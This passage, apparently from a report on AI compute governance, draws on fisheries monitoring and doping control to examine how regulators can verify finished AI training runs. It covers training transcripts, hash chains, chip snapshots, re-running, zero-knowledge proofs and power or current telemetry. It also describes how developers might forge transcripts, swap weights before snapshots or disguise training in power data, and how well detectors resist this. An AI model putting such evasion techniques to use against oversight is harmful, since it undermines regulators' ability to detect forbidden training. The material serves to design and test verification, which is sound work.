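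In some fleets, logbooks record far less of the catch than cameras do. *Precision of Data from Alternative Fisheries Monitoring Sources* (2018) compared the two for tuna boats fishing with long lines of hooks off Palau. Catch rates from the cameras were about ten times those in the logbooks, which also listed only about half as many species. Port inspections also recorded less than the cameras did. On three trips with cameras, the footage showed crews keeping 22 species besides tunas and billfish, but the port samplers had no total for these. Even for tuna, the cameras gave a catch rate 41% higher than the port samples.

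In Palau, crews on boats with cameras kept logbooks no better than crews on boats without them. In Australia, logbooks became more accurate after the cameras arrived, according to an analysis reported in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Electronic Monitoring on Fishing Vessels Improves Self-Reporting* (2019). A likely explanation is that Australian crews knew the fisheries authority would compare the footage with their entries and could act on any difference. Cameras are unlikely to change what people write down if nobody follows up on the footage. Even where crews don't improve, scientists can use the comparison to correct the catch data. *The capability of electronic monitoring to measure logbook reporting performance* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2025) studies this use.

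Crews also physically control the cameras, so they can leave a lens dirty or work outside its view. The 95% requirement still allows a boat that fishes 200 days a year to go ten days without footage. A crew that chooses those days may leave out the only ones worth watching, whereas losing ten random days would hardly matter.

Comparing two records is a weak check if the same person controls both. Fishing boats and fish buyers must each report a landing so that officials can compare the reports. Carlos Rafael owned one of the largest fishing fleets in New England and also the company that bought its fish. From 2012 to early 2016, he falsely reported nearly 800,000 pounds (about 355 tonnes) of fish, often by recording species with strict quotas as haddock, which had a generous one. His boats' reports matched his company's. The scheme came to light when he described it to undercover tax agents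 posing as people who wanted to buy his business. In 2017, a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

### Doping control

An athlete can take a banned drug in training and still benefit from it in competition after it has cleared the body. Testing only at competitions would miss this. Anti-doping agencies therefore require top athletes to file their whereabouts each quarter, including where they will sleep and one hour each day when a tester can be sure to find them. Athletes can update the filing when their plans change. Agencies use the filings to plan unannounced tests.

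The penalty begins only with the third missed test or filing failure in 12 months. This protects athletes who forget or whose train is late, but an athlete who has just taken a banned substance can use one of the two unpenalized misses to avoid a test. MSHA's rule on refused inspections has a similar weakness.

Some doping leaves little or nothing for a drug test to find. A transfusion of the athlete's own stored blood introduces no foreign substance, and injected erythropoietin, a hormone that increases red blood cells, may disappear within days while the extra cells last for weeks. The Athlete Biological Passport, in use since 2009, tracks the effects of doping on the blood instead. Laboratories measure several blood values over months or years, and a statistical model uses the earlier results to calculate the athlete's expected range. If a value falls outside that range, experts consider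 whether altitude, illness or dehydration could explain it. The passport extends the detection window from days to weeks, but careful athletes can still take small, regular doses that keep their values within range.

Agencies also keep the samples. A frozen urine sample preserves what was in the athlete's body on one day, and a laboratory can test it again years later with better methods. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) retested samples from the London Games, as did the International Testing Agency, an independent body that took over the work in 2018. The agency published the results in *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022).

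The two organisations retested 2,727 samples from athletes from 121 countries and found 73 violations, including 36 in weightlifting and 28 in athletics. The IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46, because withdrawing one medal could move up more than one athlete. Most of the violations involved anabolic steroids, which laboratories detected by testing for long-term metabolites, breakdown products that stay in the urine much longer than the drug itself. That test did not exist in 2012, so the athletes had passed the best check available at the time.

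The 73 violations amount to 2.7% of the samples, but the organisations chose samples by risk, so this figure doesn't estimate how many athletes doped. The IOC's *The International Olympic Committee reanalyses further London 2012 samples for banned substances* reports 48 violations from the first 500 or so retests, almost one in ten. The remaining 2,200 or so produced 25, about one in ninety. Part of the early effort followed an investigation by the Canadian lawyer Richard McLaren into organised doping in Russia. After that investigation, the IOC had another 138 samples from 111 Russian athletes retested, according to an IOC update (2017).

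The timing of retests also affects how many athletes are sanctioned. Limited retests of Beijing samples in 2009 and London samples in 2015 led to sanctions against only six athletes, according to another IOC (2017) statement. An agency that retests early may not yet have the necessary method, while one that waits too long loses the right to punish. The limit for London was eight years, and the World Anti-Doping Agency has since extended it to ten for samples from 2015 onwards. Even when retests succeeded, the athletes who should have won in London received their medals years later, after the occasion had passed.

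A stored sample is reliable evidence only if the people storing it can be trusted. McLaren reported in 2016 that, during the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials passed urine bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall at night, opened their supposedly tamper-proof caps, and replaced the contents with clean urine. Investigators found evidence of the swaps in scratches inside the caps, salt levels that no healthy person would produce, and male DNA in two samples from female ice hockey players.

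The Moscow laboratory's computer records are a second example. The World Anti-Doping Agency obtained one copy of the laboratory's database from a whistleblower in 2017 and another from the Russian authorities in January 2019. Investigators compared the two and found that somebody had deleted or altered hundreds of entries pointing to possible doping. Without the earlier copy, they would have found this much harder to prove.

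### What makes late evidence reliable

The table sorts the four systems by the features that let an inspector trust evidence after the activity has ended.

| | Commitment before the inspection is known | Second recorder | Physical trace | Retention compared with the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel plants | Daily mailbox entries | Cameras, proposed for enrichment plants | The uranium, until it leaves | Days, so shorter; random dates compensate |
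| Laboratory studies | Study plan | Quality assurance, which the laboratory employs | Stored specimens | Usually years, so longer |
| Fishing trips | Logbook | Tracking unit, cameras, buyers | Landed fish, but not discards | Long enough if the agency collects the footage |
| Doping control | Whereabouts only | Testing agency's blood profiles | Urine and blood | Up to ten years, so much longer |

A commitment prevents the declarer from changing the account to fit the inspection, but it doesn't make the account true. Craven's staff could have locked their false notebook entries in a sealed mailbox every evening. The nuclear scheme works because inspectors can also weigh and measure the uranium and compare the results with the declared account. Developers could commit to their training records in a similar way, but the regulator would still need something to check them against.

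The second recorder is valuable when its interests differ from the first recorder's and the first can't reach its records. Rafael's buying company did not meet the first condition, and the cameras on a fishing boat only partly meet the second. A cloud provider would mostly meet both, but a developer with its own data centres is closer to Rafael's position.

AI differs most from these sectors in its lack of physical traces. Urine retains the products of a drug and a fuel assembly contains its uranium whether or not anybody recorded it, whereas chips keep no residue of the last job. The nearest equivalent is a checkpoint, but the developer makes it, chooses when to save it and can delete it. The automatic snapshots that Shavit proposes would take those choices away from the developer.

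If records are kept for longer than the interval between inspections, each inspection can cover the whole period since the last one. The nuclear scheme works with shorter retention because the operator can't predict the inspection dates, but it misses many individual items. The London retests are a reason to keep evidence for longer than the interval requires. If a regulator let developers delete their checkpoints after passing an audit, the developers would save on storage, but nobody could later run newly invented tests for dangerous abilities on those checkpoints.

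## Checking a finished training run from its records

An inspector who arrives after a training run ends has to work from what the developer saved. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights on the first section's cluster of 100,000 chips. The run takes $10^{26}$ operations and 29 days, and the inspector arrives two months after it ends. At $2 per chip-hour, the chip time cost about $139 million, so nobody will repeat the whole run to check it. The inspector needs records that can be checked in parts, and some reason to believe that they describe the actual run.

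### What the developer has to save

Shavit calls the record of a run its training transcript. It consists of the settings, the training data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints saved during training. An inspector would also want to know which chips were used and how the model scored on tests.

| Part of the record | What the developer saves | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | The exact training program and the software libraries under it | Another version may produce different weights |
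| Data list | Every batch of data, in order | Repeating an update, and searching for forbidden material |
| Settings | Batch size, size of each adjustment, measure of error | They determine how each batch changes the weights |
| Random seeds | The numbers that fix the starting weights and the shuffling of the data | Repeating the run's random choices |
| Chip allocation | Which chips worked on the run, and when | Comparison with the chips' own logs and the provider's bill |
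| Checkpoints | The weights at regular points, with the optimiser's values | Starting points for re-running |
| Evaluation results | Each test, its score and the checkpoint tested | Repeating the test on the same weights |

The optimiser is the part of the training program that calculates how far to adjust each weight. The usual kind keeps running averages for every weight, and a checkpoint without them isn't enough to continue the run exactly.

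### Hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256 function. Changing a single weight in the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. A developer can link the daily entries of a record by including each hash in the calculation of the next:

$$h_t = \mathrm{Hash}(h_{t-1}, r_t)$$

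Here $r_t$ is the entry for day $t$ and $h_t$ is the hash for that day. Suppose that on day 20 the developer replaces the data list for day 3 with a more innocent one. This changes $h_3$, and therefore every later hash. If only the developer holds the hashes, it can recompute the whole chain in moments and nobody will notice. The developer therefore has to lodge each day's hash with the regulator or another outsider. An inspector can later recompute the chain from the records and compare the result with the lodged hashes.

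For a large dataset, the developer can use a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. To show that one example belongs to a dataset of a billion without revealing the others, the developer discloses that example and 30 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

The chain exposes later changes to an entry, but not an entry that was false from the start, such as a list of harmless data filed after a day of training on forbidden data. The sealed mailbox at nuclear fuel plants has the same limitation. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang present a design and note that a developer could even file consistent hashes for computing that never took place. They conclude that the scheme needs an independent witness.

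### Storing the checkpoints

At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of the trillion-weight model is 2 terabytes (TB), about 60 billion times the size of its hash. A checkpoint from which training can resume also includes the optimiser's values. If the optimiser keeps two averages and a more precise copy for each weight, at four bytes each, the total is 14 TB.

Keeping 100 complete checkpoints for a year would still cost only about $860,000, or 0.6% of the cost of the run. This assumes a price of roughly $620 per TB, based on Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who put the cost of storing 81 TB at about $50,000 a year. The regulator would need to store only the 100 hashes, which fit in 3,200 bytes. But a hash can confirm that a checkpoint is the original and can't recreate a deleted one, so the regulator has to require developers to keep the checkpoints.

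How long the weights are kept matters as much as how much space they take. The 81 TB in the 2026 design hold the weights from the latest 100 updates of a model with 405 billion weights, at 810 GB per update. The design puts an update at about a second, but a run of the size it describes, with 100,000 updates, would take closer to a minute for each. The stored weights therefore go back between two minutes and two hours, which is useful to an auditor watching the run live but not to an inspector who comes each quarter. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 updates would take 81,000 TB and cost about $50 million a year. The practical alternative, which the design also allows, is to keep occasional complete checkpoints and recompute the updates between them.

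### Snapshots that the chips take

Shavit's 2023 proposal, on which much of the later work builds, is meant to catch false records by having the chips keep their own. At random moments, software built into the chip briefly freezes it, copies the weights in its memory to storage, and computes their hash. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the built-in software can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the regulator trusts. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

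A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a slice of it. But a slice has millions or billions of numbers, and two different runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same ones. The developer therefore has to hand over a transcript that leads to that slice. If there is no matching transcript, or if the matching transcript describes a forbidden run, the inspector has grounds for action.

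Inspectors also have to examine a sample of chips in person, because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features. Most ways of doing so visibly damage the chip. For each chip in the sample, the inspector checks the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for tampering. A developer who doesn't want inspectors in the building could send the chips to a neutral site instead.

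Shavit's formula gives the number of chips, $s$, to examine in each inspection period:

$$s \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1 - \frac{H}{aTC}\left(1 - e^{-fT_m}\right)\right)} \times \frac{T_m}{T}$$

$H$ is the amount of training the rule allows, $a$ is the number of operations a chip performs in a day, and $T$ is the length of the run in days. The run needs $H/(aT)$ chips, so the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part is $H/(aTC)$, where $C$ is the developer's total number of chips. Each chip takes $f$ snapshots a day on average, so the chance that it took at least one in an inspection period of $T_m$ days is $1 - e^{-fT_m}$. The desired chance of detection is $p$.

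One of Shavit's cases has a limit of $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations and a developer with 100,000 chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second. A chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, and inspectors come every 30 days. If the run lasts 30 days, it needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total, and 95% of those will have taken a snapshot. Each chip that inspectors pick therefore has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence. For a 90% chance of finding some, they have to examine 63 chips a month, or about 760 a year. (Shavit's table gives 771, the result for a run spread over a full year.)

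The guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit. Snapshots from the first $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations look the same as those from a run that stopped within the limit, so the evidence has to come from the second half of the run.

Visits are bad at catching short runs, but chip snapshots catch a short run more easily than a long one of the same size. Shortening the 30-day run to 8 days takes about 14,300 chips. Only 55% of them will have taken a snapshot, but the run uses so many chips that sampling 29 is now enough to detect it. Shavit proves more generally that a developer can't lower the chance of detection by spreading a run over more chips for less time.

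Small runs are much harder to find. If all 512 chips used for R1's reinforcement learning had been among these 100,000, only 28% would have taken a snapshot in 80 hours. Inspectors would have to examine nearly 1,600 chips for a 90% chance of finding one that had, and examining 63, as in the example, would succeed about 9% of the time. Daily snapshots would reduce the 1,600 to about 465, but they would also interrupt training ten times as often.

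The staffing looks manageable for large runs. Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as those above, and estimates that inspectors would need to examine 232,000 chips a year to catch any run of about $10^{25}$ operations. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

The proposal includes a design and calculations but no experiment. Owners already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2023, many of which lack the necessary security features. The same chips also run other work, such as climate models, which their built-in software cannot easily distinguish from AI work. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips, so the guarantee would cover only the rest. Small projects would also bear a record-keeping burden, because a slice of weights with no transcript could belong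 to a run of any size, and developers would therefore have to keep transcripts even for minor experiments.

### Re-running part of a run

An inspector needs a way to test the transcript, whether or not a chip took a snapshot. The basic method comes from proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way for developers to prove they had trained a model. In Shavit's description, the checker confirms that the starting weights look random, then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the checker reruns training from the earlier checkpoint with the recorded data and settings, and compares the resulting weights with the later checkpoint. The record passes if the difference is below a set tolerance.

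The cost of re-running depends on how many checkpoints the developer kept. With 100 stretches between checkpoints, re-running one takes 1% of the original computing, or about $1.4 million in the trillion-weight example. If a tenth of the stretches are false, the inspector must re-run 20 of them, at a cost of $28 million, for a 90% chance of picking at least one false stretch. With 1,000 shorter stretches, re-running 22 is enough and costs $3 million, but storing ten times as many checkpoints raises the storage cost to almost $9 million a year. The total with one year of storage still falls from about $29 million to $12 million. As with sampling whole runs, a single false stretch is much harder to find. Re-running 20 of 100 stretches gives a 20% chance of finding it, and re-running 22 of 1,000 gives a 2.2% chance.

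Rerunning training from an accurate record won't reproduce the original results exactly. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps seven digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. The thousands of small processors inside a chip finish in a slightly different order each time, and the tiny differences this causes grow with every update. Different types of chip also round and add in different ways. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate some mismatch, enough that honest developers pass the test but not so much that others can cheat.

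Developers can remove most of this variation by forcing the chips to add in a fixed order, which slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the effect on a model with 7 billion weights, trained on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Training took 1.6% longer when the model read passages of 2,048 text fragments, 3.9% longer at 4,096 and 8.2% longer at 8,192. Their set-up didn't split the calculations of a single layer among several chips, which developers of very large models often do. When layers are split this way, the fixed-order settings they tested cut the speed at which the chips exchange data by 64% to 89%. The group thinks that custom software could recover most of the lost speed.

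Hardware faults would still cause mismatches. Chips at large data centres silently get a calculation wrong about once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, according to figures the paper cites. A run of 10 million chip-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors, so a regulator can't treat every mismatch as fraud. Nobody yet has a reliable test to distinguish these errors from deliberate changes that imitate them.

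Re-running training also exposes the developer's secrets to whoever does it. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have vetted, with no outside connection and no lasting storage. The developer first gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript. Later, it loads the real files into the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, repeats the selected stretches of training and reports a pass or a fail. The same cluster can search the data for forbidden material or repeat the developer's safety tests on the final weights. Because chips differ in how they round, each type of chip might need its own trusted cluster.

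### Ruling out a false transcript

A successful re-run shows that the recorded data and code lead from one checkpoint to the next, but it doesn't prove that the developer originally got there that way. Researchers have found ways to make false records that pass the original proof-of-learning check. Jia and colleagues designed that check to stop an outsider from claiming somebody else's model. Shavit's problem is harder, because a developer hiding a forbidden run has the true transcript to start from and may be willing to use more computing power on a false one than on the run itself.

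Choi and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023 under the name proof of training data. Baker and colleagues divide the task in two: the declared work must really produce the declared results, and it must be impractical to make such a declaration without doing the work. Re-running deals with the first part. For the second, the checker adds conditions that a false record would struggle to meet:

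- The starting weights and the order of the data must come from random numbers that the developer didn't choose.
- Each checkpoint must show signs of having memorised the data that the model saw most recently.
- The weights must not jump abruptly between checkpoints.

Some of these tests take little enough computation to run on every stretch of training. This helps catch a false record that may be wrong at only a few points, which a random sample would probably miss. Experiments support several of the conditions, but Baker and colleagues describe the testing so far as limited, and it is unclear which combination would be enough. Inspectors also need to check the developer's code, since a program that looks like training could do something else.

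The inspector has a lasting advantage because the developer must commit to a transcript without knowing all the tests it will face. Shavit suggests keeping some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, and having the developer commit to its data and settings before training starts. The developer can't know then when the chips will take their snapshots or what weights the snapshots will contain, so it can't tailor a false data list to match them.

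This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so nobody can put that data in a random order in advance. An inspector would need the model's stored attempts, the random seeds used to generate them and their scores. A trusted cluster could then use a checkpoint to repeat some attempts and check that they come out the same. Scoring is easiest to verify when a fixed rule decides it, such as whether a program passes its tests. If another model does the scoring, that model's training record must be checked too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore recommend starting with rule-based training like R1's.

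The surveys differ on how ready each step is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, dated November 2024 and released more widely in 2025, rates a registry of training transcripts as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. It considers re-running immature, with at least two more years of development needed, and objects that the method requires access to code that governments might guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters and tests for deceptive code and data among the unsolved problems. A regulator could therefore demand transcripts now and develop the tests while the records accumulate, if developers keep the checkpoints.

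### Signed records made during training

Another way to prevent false entries is to have the training platform keep the records instead of the developer. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a platform. The developer uploads a model, a dataset and settings. The platform trains the model in a sealed software environment, records the inputs and outputs, hashes every file, and signs the result with its own key. Anyone with the platform's public key can then check that a model, dataset or log is the one in the record.

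The group ran training jobs of different lengths on a single Nvidia RTX 3060, a gaming chip. Producing the signed record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether the training took 13 seconds or 231. This added 3% to the shortest job and 0.2% to the longest. The record would take longer to produce for a very large model, because hashing time grows with file size. At 10 GB a second, a speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give for one current network processor, hashing a 2 TB checkpoint would take a little over three minutes, which is still negligible in a 29-day run.

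The platform's restrictions on developers are a harder problem. Developers can't run their own code on it, because that code could interfere with the record. The platform currently offers only two standard kinds of task, classification and regression, so it can't train a language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. Other systems instead rely on security hardware, which could eventually allow developers more freedom. One of these, AICert, covers fine-tuning, but only in a software environment that its makers have prepared.

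A valid signature shows that the platform trained this model on this dataset with these settings, and that nobody has changed the files since. It doesn't show whether the data are harmful, because the platform doesn't check for that. An inspector also has to trust the platform's operator and the security of its signing key. If a developer ran the platform in its own data centre, the inspector would still have to trust the developer. A public agency or an independent company would have to run it instead, and would need enough computing capacity to train every developer's models.

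### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation came out as claimed without revealing the inputs. A developer could use one to prove that it followed its declared training procedure while keeping the weights, data and code secret, and the inspector wouldn't need a trusted cluster. But Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself.

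Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues review earlier systems, including ZKML and zkLLM, which prove that a finished model produced a given output, and zkDL and VeriLoRA, which prove steps of training. The table compares them with the 2026 design.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time for one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One output | 81 million weights | About an hour |
| zkLLM | One output | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
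| zkDL | Training of image-recognition models | Tens of millions | Not given in the review |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning update | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled parts of a pretraining run | Not built; designed for hundreds of billions | An estimated 7 hours for one complete update, on 1,024 chips |

At VeriLoRA's speed, proving 1,000 fine-tuning updates one after another would take nearly three days. That might be tolerable for an important model, though many fine-tuning runs take only hours. All four earlier systems also replace the chips' rounded arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. This is a problem if the proof is meant to show what happened on the chips.

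The 2026 design saves effort by requiring proofs for only a sample of the calculations. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer carries out one update on them and proves that it followed the declared procedure, which links the commitments to actual training computation. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer at every update, and a device outside the developer's control hashes the traffic between servers. The auditor signs the chain of hashes so that it can't be changed, and only then chooses which updates and numbers to check. The developer repeats those calculations on its own chips and proves that the results match the signed hashes.

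For each block of results, the auditor checks 4,605 randomly chosen numbers. The chance of missing every wrong number is about 1 in $10^{20}$ if at least 1% are wrong, but 63% if only 0.01% are. The paper makes a similar calculation for data that the developer left out of its declaration. Seven random checks give a 99% chance of exposing a developer who secretly doubled the amount of data, and 49 checks give the same chance if the developer added 10%. By the same formula, an extra 1% would take 463 checks. Small additions may be the more worrying case, because a small amount of specialised data can give a model a dangerous skill.

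The design could also enforce a compute threshold. Each proof would carry a running total of operations, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof once the total passed the declared maximum. An inspector could then verify the size of a run without learning how the model works.

The paper estimates that a single small check would cost about $12 and a full proof of one update about $14,000. For a run of 100,000 updates, it suggests around 10,600 checks, ten of them full proofs, for a total of $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. It puts the total added cost of training at 2% to 10%, most of which comes from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order.

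These totals are projections. The group measured the overhead of fixed-order training on a model 58 times smaller than the one in its estimate, and it estimated the overhead of the proofs from assumed speeds. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the calculation that adjusts a full language model's weights in the chips' own arithmetic. The group's first target is a model with a million weights, and it accepts that it would have to redesign the scheme if that fails. It thinks a working version is possible by about mid-2029, but only if separate groups solve 13 open problems in parallel.

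The design covers the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every text fragment. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each fragment, or reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and R1 came from applying reinforcement learning to it, so the design would cover neither stage. It also excludes runs spread across several data centres. For the next few years, a regulator should probably plan on transcripts and re-running, and treat zero-knowledge proofs as a possible later replacement for the trusted cluster.

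### Runs that are missing from the records

Hash chains, re-running, signed records and zero-knowledge proofs can test only the runs that a developer presents. Chip snapshots are the only method in this section that can directly reveal an unrecorded run, because they come from the chips rather than from the developer's declarations. To find such runs, the regulator also needs to know which chips exist and who owns them. Shavit proposes a directory that tracks each chip from the factory, which he considers feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023.

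Without snapshots, an inspector can look for a missing run using what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. The inspector calculates how many chip-hours the cluster could have supplied, subtracts those that verified runs used, and checks whether the remainder is big enough for a forbidden run. The cluster of 100,000 chips can supply about 218 million chip-hours in a 91-day quarter. A run of $10^{25}$ operations takes nearly 7 million, or 3.2%, so an account that balances to within 3% rules it out. R1's reinforcement learning took 41,000 chip-hours, and to rule out a run of that size, the account would have to balance to within 0.02%.

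A real cluster is unlikely to put all its capacity into successful training runs. Chips break down or wait for work, and developers abandon runs that went wrong, so the account has to include records of failures too. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run can therefore use more operations than its transcript requires, and a developer could claim that hidden work was just this repetition. Compute accounting can rule out a large secret run on known chips, but it could miss many small ones, and it can't detect any run on chips that the regulator doesn't know about.

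The figure for total computing also has to come from a source other than the developer's own records, such as a cloud provider's bill or a meter on the chips' power supply.

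## Meters and network recorders that stay between visits

A power meter at a data centre can run all year, so an inspector who arrives in March can see how much electricity the chips drew in January. At 20 readings a second and two bytes a reading, 91 days of power data take up only about 315 MB. If the meter keeps working and nobody tampers with it, even a run of a few hours leaves evidence that lasts until the next quarterly visit. It is less certain whether an inspector can tell from that evidence what the chips were doing.

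### How training differs from serving

A model that serves customers runs forward passes, in which data goes through its layers to produce the next fragment of text. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and an update that makes those changes. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as serving for the same amount of text.

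The timing of the power draw distinguishes training from serving better than total energy does, because a busy service can use as much energy as a training run. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same update. They calculate together at high power, then draw about 30% less while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Serving has no steady rhythm because requests arrive at random and the software regroups them at every step.

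Training and deployment also produce different network traffic. Training chips exchange large blocks of data with each other at every update, but the cluster needs to send little outside until somebody copies out the weights. A chatbot service constantly sends small messages to its customers.

### Training detected in a data centre's power

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter for a whole facility could detect the rhythm of training. They simulated a data centre in which one large job took 90% of the AI load and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. They generated 200 five-minute recordings with the large job training and 200 with it serving.

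The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The team's method cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how far every frequency stands out from the rest, and it then searches for the slowly changing frequency that stands out most over the whole recording:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(k_j) - \sum_{j=2}^{N} |k_j - k_{j-1}|\right]$$

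Here $N$ is the number of frames, $k_j$ is the frequency step chosen in frame $j$, and $L_j(k_j)$ is how far that frequency stands out, on a logarithmic scale. The second sum penalises jumps in frequency between frames, so random noise is less likely to be mistaken for a drifting rhythm.

The team set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would raise a false alarm. The method detected 96% to 100% of recordings that contained one, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, so an ordinary billing meter that reports every 15 minutes would not work.

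A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day. The team therefore combined the windows. For each one, $p$ is roughly the share of 5,000 simulated serving windows that scored at least as high, and the window contributes a factor

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

The test raises an alarm when the product of these factors exceeds 1,000. Three quarters of ordinary windows shrink the product. A window in the top 1% multiplies it by at least 5, so five in a row raise the alarm within 25 minutes. A run whose windows outscore all 5,000 comparison windows raises it after two windows, or ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test gave three false alarms.

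The team also simulated developers who tried to hide their training. Most attempts failed, and the method still detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings in the main comparison. The strongest attempt hid up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the combined test caught 87% of those runs. Hiding this way also took 93% more compute to reach the same result. At that rate, the $10^{26}$-operation run on 100,000 chips in the previous section would take 56 days instead of 29 and cost $268 million instead of $139 million. Tuning the training settings reduced the extra compute to 81%. Both figures come from a model with only 30 million weights and could be quite different for a large model.

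### What the delay means for short and long runs

Against this strongest attempt, the test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The table shows how far the training would have got by then, assuming the developer uses the same chips and needs 93% more time.

| Length if not hidden | Length if hidden | Done after 1 hour (44% caught) | Done after 6 hours (75% caught) | Done after 24 hours (87% caught) |
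|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.9 days | 2% | 13% | 52% |
| 1 week | 13.5 days | 0.3% | 2% | 7% |
| 1 month | 58 days | 0.07% | 0.4% | 2% |

The regulator has much more time to act on a longer run but is only slightly more likely to catch it. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not accumulate at all, so the test would not have flagged them however long it continued. If that holds beyond the single day the team simulated, the test would still catch about 87% of runs after a week or a month.

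An alarm also stops nothing until somebody responds. Suppose it comes after six hours and inspectors take another two days to arrive. By then the hidden one-day run has ended, the one-week run is about 17% complete, and the one-month run is about 4% complete. To stop a one-day run, the regulator would need the power to order a pause as soon as the alarm sounds, or an evaluator already on site. Otherwise, inspectors would mainly use the alarm to decide which days' records to demand.

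### Declared work checked from a chip's supply current

A probe on a single chip can respond much faster. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a GPU (the kind of chip most developers train on). He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a model of 168 million weights or sat idle. He then fitted a detector to recordings of the declared work alone (reading prompts, writing answers and idling). The detector flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of forbidden work.

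The detector checks current in five-second windows and raises an alarm when three of five successive windows look abnormal. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 scored episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside declared serving. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, although in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of that time was idle and only 28 minutes were serving. No false alarm occurred during serving, but with so little data the true rate during serving could be as high as six an hour.

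The method depends heavily on the reference recordings. If they leave out a kind of declared work, the detector can give false alarms almost continuously whenever the chip does that work, but the inspector at least knows that something is wrong. If they contain undeclared work, the detector can miss hidden training and give no sign of a fault. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later run some known training to check that the detector still responds. The recordings should also span several days, because a detector using a reference from one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

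An alarm from this detector means that the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself prove a violation.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took the opposite approach and taught a detector to recognise training. They also used a current probe on one H200, and recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The detector sorted samples into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data. They then recorded another 680 samples of training disguised in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. After being trained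 on other disguises, the detector caught at least 99% of samples for three of the four. For the fourth it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, and an extra rule raised this to at least 98%.

These results may not carry over to another setup. Kimpson tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors on his own recordings. One caught all three hidden runs he tested but also labelled every sample of prompt reading as training. The other made few such errors but missed one hidden run completely.

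### Counters inside the chip

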